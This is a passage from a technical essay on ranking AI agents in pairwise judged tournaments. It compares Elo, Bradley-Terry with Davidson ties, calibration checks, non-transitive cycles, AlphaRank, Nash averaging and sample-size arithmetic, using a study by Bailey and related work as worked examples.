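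The assumption of fixed ability also caused a problem. OpenAI had changed the model behind the name GPT-4 in June 2023, and the site had combined the votes for both versions. After separating them, Chiang and colleagues found that the March version rated 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the March version. But the mix of visitors and questions could also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never faced the models that arrived later. The team put the March version back online to find out, and it still did well in the first 1,000 new votes.

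The later paper by Chiang and colleagues also corrects for uneven sampling, since the site more often shows pairs whose order is still uncertain. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, this would hardly matter, because every pair would imply the same abilities. In practice, different pairs imply slightly different abilities, and the pairs with the most votes would affect the ratings most. The team therefore gives less weight to each vote on a common pair and more to each vote on a rare one, as though all pairs had been equally likely to be shown. *Arena-Rank*, the program LMArena released for computing all its leaderboards, still uses the Bradley-Terry model and also reweights results for models with few comparisons. The site has since changed its display and now gives the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly have.

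Some evidence counts against switching from Elo to Bradley-Terry. Daynauth and colleagues fitted several methods to three quarters of the Arena data and used them to predict the number of wins in the rest. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, Elo reached 0.90 and Bradley-Terry 0.82. They attribute Bradley-Terry's lower score to the uneven schedule, in which some models had fewer than 1,000 comparisons and others over 30,000. Bradley-Terry did especially badly on models that won most of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo. For large, uneven collections they recommend Glicko, a method related to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

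On their smaller collection, where every model had between 501 and 529 comparisons, Elo and Bradley-Terry predicted equally well. They prefer Bradley-Terry there because it needs no tuning and its ranking matched majority judgments slightly more often. When most judgments put A above B and B above C, its ranking agreed in 57% of cases, compared with 53% for Elo. Bailey's tournaments resemble this collection more than they resemble the Arena.

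### What to do with ties

Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. This is easy to do and treats both sides fairly, but it loses the distinction between ties and evenly split wins. A hundred ties between two agents give the same estimate as fifty wins each, even though the judge could not separate the answers in the first case and had clear preferences in the second. Those preferences may have balanced because, perhaps, one agent was better at economics and the other at law. The half-win method also can't predict how often future comparisons will end in a tie.

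Roger Davidson's 1970 model treats a tie as a third outcome. Each outcome of a comparison between A and B gets a weight:

- A wins: e<sup>*s*<sub>A</sub></sup>
- B wins: e<sup>*s*<sub>B</sub></sup>
- tie: ν √(e<sup>*s*<sub>A</sub></sup> e<sup>*s*<sub>B</sub></sup>)

The parameter ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are, and the square root makes them most likely when the two abilities are close. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three turns them into probabilities. With *r* = e<sup>*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub></sup>, these are

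*P*(A wins) = *r* / (1 + *r* + ν√*r*)

*P*(tie) = ν√*r* / (1 + *r* + ν√*r*)

*P*(B wins) = 1 / (1 + *r* + ν√*r*)

Suppose A's ability is 0.5 higher than B's and ν is 0.6. Then *r* is 1.649, its square root is 1.284, and the tie term is 0.6 × 1.284 = 0.770. The denominator is 3.419. A wins 48% of comparisons, B wins 29%, and 23% are ties.

Among comparisons that don't end in a tie, the odds on A are *r*, as in the original Bradley-Terry model. Setting ν to zero removes ties and brings that model back. Under the half-win method, A's average score in the same example is 0.48 plus half of 0.23, or about 0.595, which corresponds to a difference of 0.38 in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, rather than 0.5. Frequent ties therefore make the agents look closer together under the half-win method than under Davidson's.

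The main alternative to Davidson's model is one that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967. It assumes that a judge perceives some difference between two answers and declares a tie whenever that difference is too small to notice. A parameter θ, which is at least 1, sets the width of this band:

*P*(A wins) = *r* / (*r* + θ)

*P*(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θ*r*)

A tie takes up the rest. If θ equals 1 + ν, the two models predict the same share of ties between equal agents, which makes them easy to compare. With ν = 0.6 and θ = 1.6 they give:

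| Ability difference | Davidson: win / tie / loss | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% / 23% / 38% | 38% / 23% / 38% |
| 0.5 | 48% / 23% / 29% | 51% / 22% / 27% |
| 2 | 74% / 16% / 10% | 82% / 10% / 8% |

The probability of a tie falls faster under Rao-Kupper as the ability gap grows, so unequal pairs are the most useful for choosing between the models. The table also shows that an ability difference of 2 means different things in the two models, so such numbers are not comparable across them.

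Bailey chose Davidson's model with a single tie parameter, ν, for the whole pool. This assumes that two poor answers tie as often as two excellent ones if the gap in quality is the same. A judge who finds it easier to rank good answers than bad ones would violate that assumption.

### Checking the predicted probabilities

A fitted model gives a probability for every outcome, and an analyst can compare these probabilities with what happened. A calibration curve, which Bailey calls a reliability curve, groups pairwise comparisons by the model's expected score (all those near 0.7, for example) and plots each group's average actual score against that expected score. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to a diagonal line. The points in Bailey's plots do, and Bailey describes the fit as excellent.

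Two further measures look at single comparisons. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over the three outcomes. In the example above, with probabilities of 48%, 23% and 29%, a win for A gives

(1 − 0.48)² + (0 − 0.23)² + (0 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.40

The Brier score is about 0.78 for a loss and 0.92 for a tie. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, which is 0.73 for the win, 1.23 for the loss and 1.49 for the tie. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does, and it is infinite if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. The analyst averages either measure over all comparisons, and lower is better.

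Neither number means much by itself. Even if the example's probabilities were exactly right, the average Brier score would be 0.63. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.67. Close contests are hard to predict even for a perfect model, so a score has to be compared with a benchmark from the same tournament.

Good calibration also comes partly from the fitting procedure, which makes each agent's predicted total score and the predicted number of ties match the actual values. Bailey's formulas then apply the fitted probabilities to the same comparisons that produced them. The model could still have fit badly, because it has only four ability gaps and one tie parameter to fit the ten pairs that five conditions form. But a curve that groups many pairs can hide errors that cancel out. Predicting comparisons not used in the fit, as Daynauth and colleagues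 did, is a harder test.

### Bailey's table as probabilities

Ratings are easier to judge as chances of winning. The percentages below are calculated from the published ratings and abilities, and Bailey does not give them directly. "Full" means an agent with memory, context evolution and web search. The Elo column counts a tie as half a win, while the BTD column leaves ties out.

| Tournament | Comparison | Elo: expected score of the first | BTD: first's share of decisive comparisons |
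|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3 full against baseline | 73% | 74% |
| 1 | Qwen3 full against memory + evolution | 53% | 55% |
| 2 | o4-mini full against baseline | 74% | 72% |
| 2 | o4-mini full against memory | 65% | 59% |
| 2 | o4-mini memory + web against memory | 55% | 48% |
| 3 | o4-mini full against baseline | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | Qwen3 full against baseline | 69% | 81% |

The top agent in the first tournament has a clear advantage, though the baseline still wins about a quarter of the decisive comparisons. Adding web search to an agent that already has memory and context evolution makes little difference.

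In the second tournament, Elo puts memory with web search 34 points ahead of memory alone, while the BTD model puts memory alone ahead by 0.06. Both gaps are small, and there is no good reason to believe either ranking. With *K* at 32, reversing the last verdict between two agents moves the gap between them by 64 points, so a single late result could have changed the Elo order.

The widest disagreement is over the full Qwen3 agent and its baseline in the third tournament, at 69% against 81%. Ties could explain part of it, because counting them as half-wins brings the agents' ratings closer together. The order of the results could explain more. The Elo ratings should also average 1200, because points only pass between agents. They do in the first tournament, but they average 1196 in the second and 1193 in the third, and rounding can't account for the difference. Each figure is a mean final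 score, according to Bailey's caption, so averaging over groups of unequal size may be responsible.

### The same agents in a different pool

The third tournament allows a stronger test, because six of its conditions had already appeared in the first two. Under the BTD model, the gap between two agents is a fact about those two agents. Adding or removing other contestants should not change it, apart from random variation. Bailey doesn't make this comparison, but simple subtraction in the results table gives the gaps:

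| Comparison | Gap in tournament 1 or 2 | Gap in tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 memory over baseline | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 full over memory | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 full over baseline | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| o4-mini memory over baseline | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| o4-mini full over memory | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini full over baseline | 0.97 | 1.61 |

Only the gap between the full o4-mini agent and the one with memory stays about the same. The full o4-mini agent's rating lead over its baseline grows from 0.97 to 1.61, which raises the share of decisive comparisons it should win from 72% to 83%. The change for Qwen3 with only memory affects a conclusion. In the first tournament it was level with the baseline, so memory by itself seemed useless, but in the third it should win 71% of decisive comparisons against the same baseline.

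The arbitrary zero can't be the cause, since it cancels out of every gap between ratings. The normalised abilities can't settle the question either, because they are multiples of the pool's average. The full o4-mini agent's normalised ability rises from 1.377 to 2.842 partly because the third pool contains weaker opponents.

Random variation may explain the difference, because each tournament sampled a limited number of verdicts. A single scale may also describe these agents poorly. Suppose the Qwen3 baseline wins about half its matches against Qwen3 with memory but loses nearly every match against o4-mini agents, while Qwen3 with memory sometimes beats them. Adding o4-mini agents to the pool would then widen the rating gap between the two Qwen3 agents, even if their results against each other stayed the same. It may be relevant that both baselines fell further behind in the mixed pool, and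 that they answered from a shorter prompt without a full persona.

The win counts for each pair could help distinguish these explanations. If the full o4-mini agent beat its baseline equally often in both tournaments, the change in the rating gap must come from their results against other opponents, and the single rating scale may be at fault. If their head-to-head results changed, sampling variation is the more likely cause, provided the questions and the agents' instructions were the same.

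## What if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A?

The shifting gaps in Bailey's third tournament raised the possibility that a single scale describes the agents poorly. The plainest way for a scale to fail is a cycle. Suppose three agents meet in 100 comparisons per pair, with these results:

| Score of the row agent | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | – | 60% |
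| C | 60% | 40% | – |

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any ranking of the three contradicts at least one result. This is the strict form of non-transitivity. In the milder form, the results give a consistent order, but the win rates don't fit the rating model. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. An actual figure of 52% or 90% would leave the order intact, but no set of Bradley-Terry abilities could reproduce all three win rates.

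### Three equal ratings

In the cycle, each agent wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. A fitted Bradley-Terry model has to reproduce those totals, so it gives all three agents the same ability and predicts 50 wins against each opponent. It would give the same ratings to three agents that split every pairing 50 to 50. The ratings therefore don't help someone choose an agent to compete against B, although A would win 60% of the time and C only 40%.

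The usual checks barely detect the problem. The model's expected score is 0.5 for every comparison. If each agent in a pair is listed first equally often, the average actual score is also 0.5, so the calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. Log loss is 0.693, only slightly worse than the 0.673 that someone who knew the true percentages would get.

Neither Elo nor the BTD model can represent such a loop, because each ranks all agents on a single scale of ability. BTD's tie parameter doesn't help, since it treats both agents in a pair alike. Bailey recognizes this limit in Elo but mistakenly says that BTD preserves loops. The payoff matrix does preserve them. Bailey runs AlphaRank on a smoothed version of that matrix and uses the BTD probabilities only to check calibration, so the mistake doesn't affect the AlphaRank results.

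### How a cycle can arise between written answers

Football teams can form a cycle because a style that works well against one opponent may work badly against another. Bailey's agents answer without seeing each other's work, so a cycle among them must come from how the judge compares answers, the mix of questions or chance.

Bailey's own criteria could produce one. Suppose three answers rank like this:

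| Criterion | Weight | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 35% | A | B | C |
| Evidence | 25% | B | C | A |
| Strategy | 25% | C | A | B |
| Stakeholders | 15% | C | A | B |

If the judge gives the whole weight of each criterion to the better of the two answers, A beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 65 to 35. A judge who instead scored each answer on every criterion and added up the scores could not produce a cycle, because the totals would all lie on one scale. GPT-4.1 returned only overall verdicts, so it is unclear which procedure they resemble.

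A perfectly consistent judge can also produce a cycle across questions. Suppose the questions are split equally between economics, law and negotiation. From best to worst, the agents rank A, B, C on economics; B, C, A on law; and C, A, B on negotiation. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the questions. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same pattern in elections, where every voter has a consistent ranking but the majority does not. Such a cycle would be useful to know about because it would mean that the agents are good at different things.

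Chance can also produce cycles. If three agents are equally good and luck decides which of each pair wins, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. A single cycle among closely matched agents is therefore weak evidence of anything other than chance.

### How often model judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for contradictions on individual questions. They used 20 language models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a public test set that includes requests for information and coding problems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, served as judges and compared the answers in pairs. The researchers showed each pair twice in each order and averaged the probabilities that the judge gave each answer. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

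For four trios of models, they then counted the instructions on which the three verdicts contradicted one another:

| Judge | With near-even preferences as ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 0.25–2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 0.25–2.0% |

The two columns differ so much because most of the contradictions involve a tie. Strict cycles, in the right-hand column, are rare for both judges. A judge might, for example, rate A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but prefer A to C. This is hardly irrational, since a judge who can't notice small differences, as the Rao-Kupper model of ties assumes, would do it regularly. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers, so averaging over both orders left many near-even preferences, which then counted as ties.

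With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, contradictions were most common when the three models were about equally good. This matters for a tournament like Bailey's, in which many of the agents share a model. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing also raised the number of instructions that produced contradictions, from 68 to 153 on the most closely matched trio. Bailey's prompt has the judge name the winner before giving reasons, which is closer to the condition with fewer contradictions. But it also allows ties, and when Xu and colleagues gave the reasoning judge that option, contradictions counted without the tie band rose from 47 to 92.

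Few of these contradictions remained when the researchers combined all the instructions, and the overall results for the 20 models contained no strict cycle. One did appear when they used a single verdict with the answers in random order, as Bailey did: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Slightly inconsistent margins were easier to find. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a contestant, was level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus too, but it scored 72%.

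Small misfits like this one are enough to disturb a ranking based on a single opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rate against one baseline model, using each of the 20 in turn as the baseline. On average, only 61% of the models kept the same place from one list to another. When every model met every other and a Bradley-Terry model combined the results, the ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. So a Bradley-Terry model can still be useful when the cycles are this mild.

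Both judges date from 2023, and GPT-4.1, which judged Bailey's tournament, is newer. There is only weak evidence here that newer judges contradict themselves less. GPT-4-Turbo did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but that compares only two models, and the advantage disappears in the count without ties.

### AlphaRank: which agents would people keep switching to?

A rating method that starts from the payoff matrix can account for cycles. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) proposed one for game-playing programs. It treats the tournament as a meta-game in which each player chooses an agent and the payoff is that agent's win rate against the opponent's choice. It then calculates which agents an imagined population would use in the long run if its members tended to copy whoever was doing better.

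Suppose 50 people all use agent A, and one of them tries agent B. From time to time two people compare results, and one may copy the other. Let *d* be B's score against A minus A's score against B, so that a 60% win rate gives *d* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The probability that a user of A copies a user of B is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−α*d*</sup>)

This is the same logistic curve used in the Elo and Bradley-Terry models. The parameter α (alpha) sets how strongly people respond to a difference in results. At zero they copy at random, and at very high values they almost always copy the better performer.

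The number of people using B goes up or down one at a time until it reaches either zero or the whole population. At every stage, the odds of a step down against a step up are e<sup>−α*d*</sup> to one. For a population of *m* people, adding up the possible paths gives the fixation probability, which is the chance that B takes over completely:

ρ = (1 − e<sup>−α*d*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−*m*α*d*</sup>)

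If the two agents are equally good, ρ is 1/*m*. With 50 people, the formula gives these chances of taking over:

| α | Newcomer that wins 60% | Newcomer that wins 50% | Newcomer that wins 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 86% | 2% | practically 0 |

Newcomers are so rare in this model that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. Between arrivals, everyone uses the same agent, so the population's history is a sequence of agents. Each newcomer is equally likely to be any of the other agents, and its chance of taking over depends only on the agent currently in use, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Over a long history, the share of time spent on each agent settles to a fixed value. These shares, called the stationary distribution, are the AlphaRank masses.

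### A four-agent example

Four agents are enough to work through the method by hand. Every pair in this matrix has met equally often:

| Score of the row agent | against A | against B | against C | against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 45% | 49% | 61% |
| B | 10% | – | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| C | 55% | 45% | – | 55% | 52% |
| D | 51% | 45% | 45% | – | 47% |

When α is very large, a newcomer that wins more than half its comparisons always takes over, and one that loses more than half never does. So C or D can replace A, A can replace B, B can replace C, and B or C can replace D. These replacements are the arrows in what Omidshafiei and colleagues call the response graph.

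In the long run, the population must leave each agent as often as it arrives there. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* now stand for the four masses. Two agents can replace A, and A can replace only B, so 2*a* = *b*. The same reasoning for the other agents gives

*b* = *c* + *d*

*c* = *a* + *d*

2*d* = *a*

The masses must add up to one, so *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1. B comes first because only A can replace it, and A has a mass of just 0.2 because two other agents can replace it. A Bradley-Terry model would rank the agents by their average scores, with A first and B last.

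The choice of α matters a great deal here. These are the masses for a population of 50:

| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

At α = 10, a 90% win rate still gives a newcomer a better chance of taking over than a 51% win rate does, so margins affect the ranking and C comes first. At α = 200, a 51% win rate is nearly as good as 90%. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. They show the same effect in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, where the population plays paper most often at intermediate values of α and returns to playing each move exactly a third of the time at high values.

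They chose the high-α limit because it is connected to what they call Markov-Conley chains. A Markov-Conley chain is a group of agents in the response graph in which every member can be reached from every other by following the arrows, and no arrow leads out. At high α, the population ends up in such a group and stays there, and agents outside it get a mass of zero. In the example, the group contains all four agents. In more general games, a graph can contain several of these groups, and then the limit does not determine how to divide the mass among them. A large but finite α avoids this problem, because the population can still occasionally move from one group to another. In a judged tournament where every pair has met and none has tied, there is only one group.

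Omidshafiei and colleagues tried the method on real programs. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, the full version received all the mass. They also ranked 56 snapshots from the training of the chess program AlphaZero. The final snapshot ranked highest, with a mass of 0.39, but one taken 86% of the way through training ranked above several later ones. The results among ten simulated football teams contained many cycles, and six of the teams received some mass.

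### A narrow champion takes everything

Suppose one agent, the champion, wins more than half its comparisons against every other agent. In a constant-sum matrix, where each pair's two scores add up to one, every other agent then scores less than half against the champion. So *d* is positive when the champion is the newcomer and negative when the champion is in use.

Let π be the champion's mass, *n* the number of agents, ρ<sub>in</sub> the champion's smallest chance of taking over from another agent and ρ<sub>out</sub> the largest chance of another agent taking over from the champion. Arrivals at the champion are then at least (1 − π)ρ<sub>in</sub> and departures at most (*n* − 1)ρ<sub>out</sub>, measured on the same scale. Arrivals and departures must balance in the long run, so

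1 − π ≤ (*n* − 1) ρ<sub>out</sub> / ρ<sub>in</sub>

As α grows, ρ<sub>in</sub> approaches one and ρ<sub>out</sub> approaches zero. The right-hand side therefore vanishes, and the champion's mass approaches one.

The argument holds however narrowly the champion wins, so a mass of 1 is not evidence of great superiority. If X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time, X gets all the mass, even though its average score is 51% and Y's is nearly 70%. A Bradley-Terry model would put Y first. X is the better choice for someone who wants an agent that no rival usually beats, and Y is better for someone who will meet a mixture of rivals.

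AlphaRank is also sensitive to luck when results are close, because at high α it matters only which agent in each pair won more often. If D in the four-agent example had won 49% of its comparisons with A instead of 51%, it would have lost to every other agent. A, B and C would then have shared the mass equally, and B would no longer have led.

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many games are enough to identify the stronger agent in every pair with a chosen level of confidence. The number grows with the inverse square of the smallest edge, so an edge of one percentage point takes about 100 times as many games as an edge of ten. If two agents are exactly equal, no finite number of games is guaranteed to be enough.

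### The even splits in Bailey's results

In Bailey's first and third tournaments, the top two agents have a mass of exactly 0.5 each. Bailey calls them co-dominant, and says more generally that mass shared among a handful of agents is a sign of cycles or specialised niches. But a cycle needs at least three agents, so the even splits need some other explanation. If two agents have all the mass in a constant-sum matrix, neither can usually beat the other, because the winner would then be a champion and would have all the mass itself.

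The top two agents may have tied exactly. At high α, they would then replace each other equally often and no other agent could replace either of them, so each would get 0.5. An exact tie would be a modest coincidence in one tournament and a bigger one in two, particularly since the BTD model predicts that the top agent in the third tournament would win 61% of its decisive comparisons with the runner-up.

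Another possibility is that the top two agents never met. Bailey reports that the comparisons were connected, but this requires only that a chain of comparisons link any two agents. If the software filled in the missing result as 50%, it would have the same effect as a tie.

The matrix may also not have been constant-sum, and here the details of Bailey's version matter. Instead of following one population that uses one agent at a time, it follows a pair of agents, one in each of two roles. At each step, one side may switch to another agent. The weight of a switch is

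α e<sup>α × gain</sup>

where the gain is the improvement in that side's score. An agent's mass is the average of its shares in the two roles.

This version needs a score for an agent paired with itself, which never happens in the tournament. The natural choice is 50%, but suppose the software used zero. If both sides start with A, the first side would switch to B to improve its score, and the second would then switch to B to bring the first side's score back to zero. The first side would then return to A, and the second would follow. If A and B each do best against the other, the process at high α can go round these four pairings indefinitely and give each agent exactly half the mass. Similar loops can arise if the two scores recorded for a pair don't add up to one. Bailey does not say which explanation is right.

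Bailey's weights also keep growing with the size of the gain, whereas in the original formula a newcomer's chance of taking over can't exceed one, however much it wins by. For an agent that scores nothing against its opponent, a switch to one that always wins gets e<sup>0.49α</sup> times the weight of a switch to a champion that wins 51% of the time. The process could therefore keep cycling among agents that beat each other by wide margins and rarely reach a champion that wins narrowly. Whether it does depends on how the software turns weights into probabilities, which is unclear from the paper. So the proof for the original method does not automatically apply to Bailey's results.

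In the second tournament, four agents share the mass, with 0.471, 0.263, 0.25 and 0.016. If no pair ties, only one pattern of wins, apart from swapping the agents' names, links four agents into a single group with no way out. It is the pattern in the worked example, and the original method always gives it masses of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the high-α limit. Bailey's figures must therefore come from the different formula, a finite α or a tie. The appendix's claim that two agents share the mass in every tournament at high α doesn't match the results table.

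These masses add little to the evidence from the other two methods. Like those methods, they place the agent with memory, context evolution and web search at or near the top. They do not show that any cycle exists or how much better the leading agents are.

### Entering the same agent twice

Agent research produces many near-copies of the same agent, because experimental conditions often differ only in a setting or two. These copies do no harm if the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but they can change the result if there is a cycle.

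Take the three-agent cycle from the start of the section and add copies of A. Each copy loses to C and beats B by 60 to 40, just as A does, and ties with A and the other copies. C now has more opponents that it usually beats, and B has more that usually beat it:

| Copies of A in the pool | C's predicted score against B (Bradley-Terry) | Mass of all the As | Mass of B | Mass of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
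| 1 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

C scores 40% against B however many copies of A are in the pool, but with ten copies the Bradley-Terry model predicts that C will beat B comfortably. AlphaRank, in its original form at high α, does no better. Each copy of A is another agent that can replace B, so the population spends less time on B as copies are added.

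A developer could exploit this by entering several versions of an agent that their favourite usually beats. The same thing can happen by accident in a pool like Bailey's third, where six agents are variants of two models.

### Rankings that deal with copies or cycles differently

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to address the problem of copies. The method finds a mixture of agents that no single agent beats on average (a Nash equilibrium) and rates each agent by its score against that mixture. For the three-agent cycle, the mixture is one third each of A, B and C. If someone adds ten copies of A, A and its copies split A's third, while B and C keep a third each.

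Omidshafiei and colleagues prefer AlphaRank because Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general and a game may have several. These problems matter little in a judged tournament, where two agents meet at a time and one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is easy to compute in such games, and if there are several, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Rowland and colleagues note that Nash averaging applies only to two-player games of this kind.

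In the four-agent example, the mixture is 10% A, 10% B and 80% C. Agents A, B and C each score exactly 50% against it, and D scores 45.6%. Nash averaging therefore ranks A, B and C equally, which reasonably describes a cycle but doesn't much help someone who has to pick one agent.

Voting theory offers another approach. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, treat each result as a vote and look for the ranking that contradicts as few votes as possible. Finding it exactly becomes impractical with many agents, so they give every agent a rating θ and approximate the count. Each time a judge prefers agent *i* to agent *j*, the method adds a penalty of

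1 / (1 + e<sup>(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*j*</sub>)/τ</sup>)

where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. It is close to zero if *i* has a much higher rating than *j* and close to one if the order is the wrong way round. A computer then adjusts the ratings to make the total as small as possible.

Lanctot and colleagues give an example with five voters who rank three candidates. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, and A beats B by four to one. C is therefore a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same pairs would rate A and C equal, because each wins six of its ten votes. The researchers prove that their method always gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating if there is one, and show that Elo sometimes doesn't. In simulated tournaments with random noise, their method recovered the true ranking better than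 the alternatives they tested when at least 59% of the results were missing.

The ratings only rank the agents, so they don't predict how often one agent will beat another. The approach also doesn't remove ambiguity when there is no Condorcet winner. In the four-agent example with 100 comparisons per pair, the orders A, B, C, D and C, A, B, D both contradict 251 verdicts, and no other order contradicts fewer. Adding a copy of an agent can also change which ranking is best. For the three-agent cycle, three rankings are equally good, but a second copy of A makes the one with C on top the best. Some other voting rules guarantee that copies make no difference.

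More recent work tends to report several measures together. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), five language-model agents played a persuasion game in settings such as insurance claims and job applications. One agent made claims, and the other could pay to check some of them before estimating the truth. The rules of the game determined the scores, so nobody had to judge the quality of the writing. The researchers still found cycles, and agents that were good at persuading were often worse at checking.

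Mahmud and colleagues reported average scores, Bradley-Terry ratings and AlphaRank, and added a measure of regret. It takes the opponent against which an agent does worst relative to the best agent in the tournament, and records the size of that shortfall. Applied to the four-agent example, with a score of 50% for an agent against itself, it gives a fourth view of the same results:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
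|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 61% | 40% | 52% | 47% |
| AlphaRank mass at high α | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of the Nash mixture | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Largest regret, in percentage points | 10 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A has the best average and the smallest regret, B has the most AlphaRank mass, and C makes up most of the Nash mixture. A reader who saw only one of these rows would not know that other rows put a different agent first. Showing the payoff matrix would take only four lines.

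## How many comparisons are enough, and comparisons of what?

In the four-agent example, AlphaRank put B first only because D scored 51% against A. A tournament would need nearly 20,000 decisive comparisons between A and D to distinguish that 51% from an even split with the usual degree of confidence, and few tournaments can run that many. Even then, the result would apply only to those two agents on the questions used. A researcher who wants to know whether a way of training agents works needs to repeat the training too.

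### The price of a close contest

By convention, a test should have at most a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the stronger agent wins a share *p* of decisive comparisons, the number needed is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match those two risks. For *p* = 0.55 this gives about 780.

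| True win rate | Elo gap | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 65% | 108 | 85 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 |

Ties don't help with this test, so if 23% of comparisons end in a tie, 780 decisive ones take about 1,000 in all.

Five conditions form ten pairs, so if Bailey spread 1,000 comparisons evenly, each pair met 100 times. On its own, a win rate from 100 decisive comparisons has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A Bradley-Terry model does better because it also uses the two agents' results against everyone else. For *k* equally strong agents with *n* comparisons per pair and no ties, the standard error of the gap between two abilities is

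√(8 / (*nk*))

or about 0.13 here. The full agent (memory, context evolution and web search) led its baseline by roughly 1 in each of the first two tournaments, which is far more than luck in the verdicts could produce. Its lead over the agent with memory and context evolution but no web search was 0.21 in the first tournament and 0.09 in the second. Neither is twice the standard error.

The same arithmetic helps explain the change noted earlier in Qwen3 with memory, which was level with its baseline in the first tournament and 0.89 ahead of it in the third. With an even schedule and no ties, the published abilities imply standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.19 for those two gaps, so the change is almost four standard errors. It is still about three after allowing for ties and for 800 comparisons instead of 1,000. Independent random error in each verdict is therefore a poor explanation, even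 allowing for this being the largest of the six changes. Better explanations are that a single scale fits the results badly, or that there is some dependence between verdicts, which these formulas do not account for.

### How far an Elo rating drifts by chance

A fitted rating becomes more precise as verdicts accumulate, but an Elo rating with a fixed *K* does not, because the thousandth result can move it as far as the first.

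Suppose an agent meets opponents whose ratings are fixed and correct, and let *x* be its current rating minus its true one. Close to the true rating, each extra point raises the expected score by *g* = *p*(1 − *p*) ln 10 / 400, which is 0.00144 against equal opponents. After each comparison,

new *x* = (1 − *Kg*) *x* + *K*(*S* − *p*)

The first term pulls the rating back towards the truth, by 4.6% of the error when *K* is 32. The second adds fresh luck, with a variance of *K*²*p*(1 − *p*). In the long run the two balance, and the variance *V* of the error satisfies

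*V* = (1 − *Kg*)² *V* + *K*² *p*(1 − *p*)

For *K* = 32 and equal opponents, *V* is about 2,845, so the standard deviation is 53 points. *V* is about 87*K* whatever the opponents' strength, so cutting *K* from 32 to 8 would halve the standard deviation.

Because of that 4.6% pull, a lucky or unlucky result loses half its effect on the rating after 15 comparisons. The final rating is therefore only about as precise as one fitted to 42 comparisons, however long the tournament runs. Each of Bailey's conditions took part in about 400 comparisons, and a rating fitted to 400 results against the same fixed opponents would have a standard deviation of 17 points.

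When two ratings both drift, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 75 points. The top two agents finished 22 points apart in the first tournament and 44 in the second, so a single pass through the results could easily have reversed their order.

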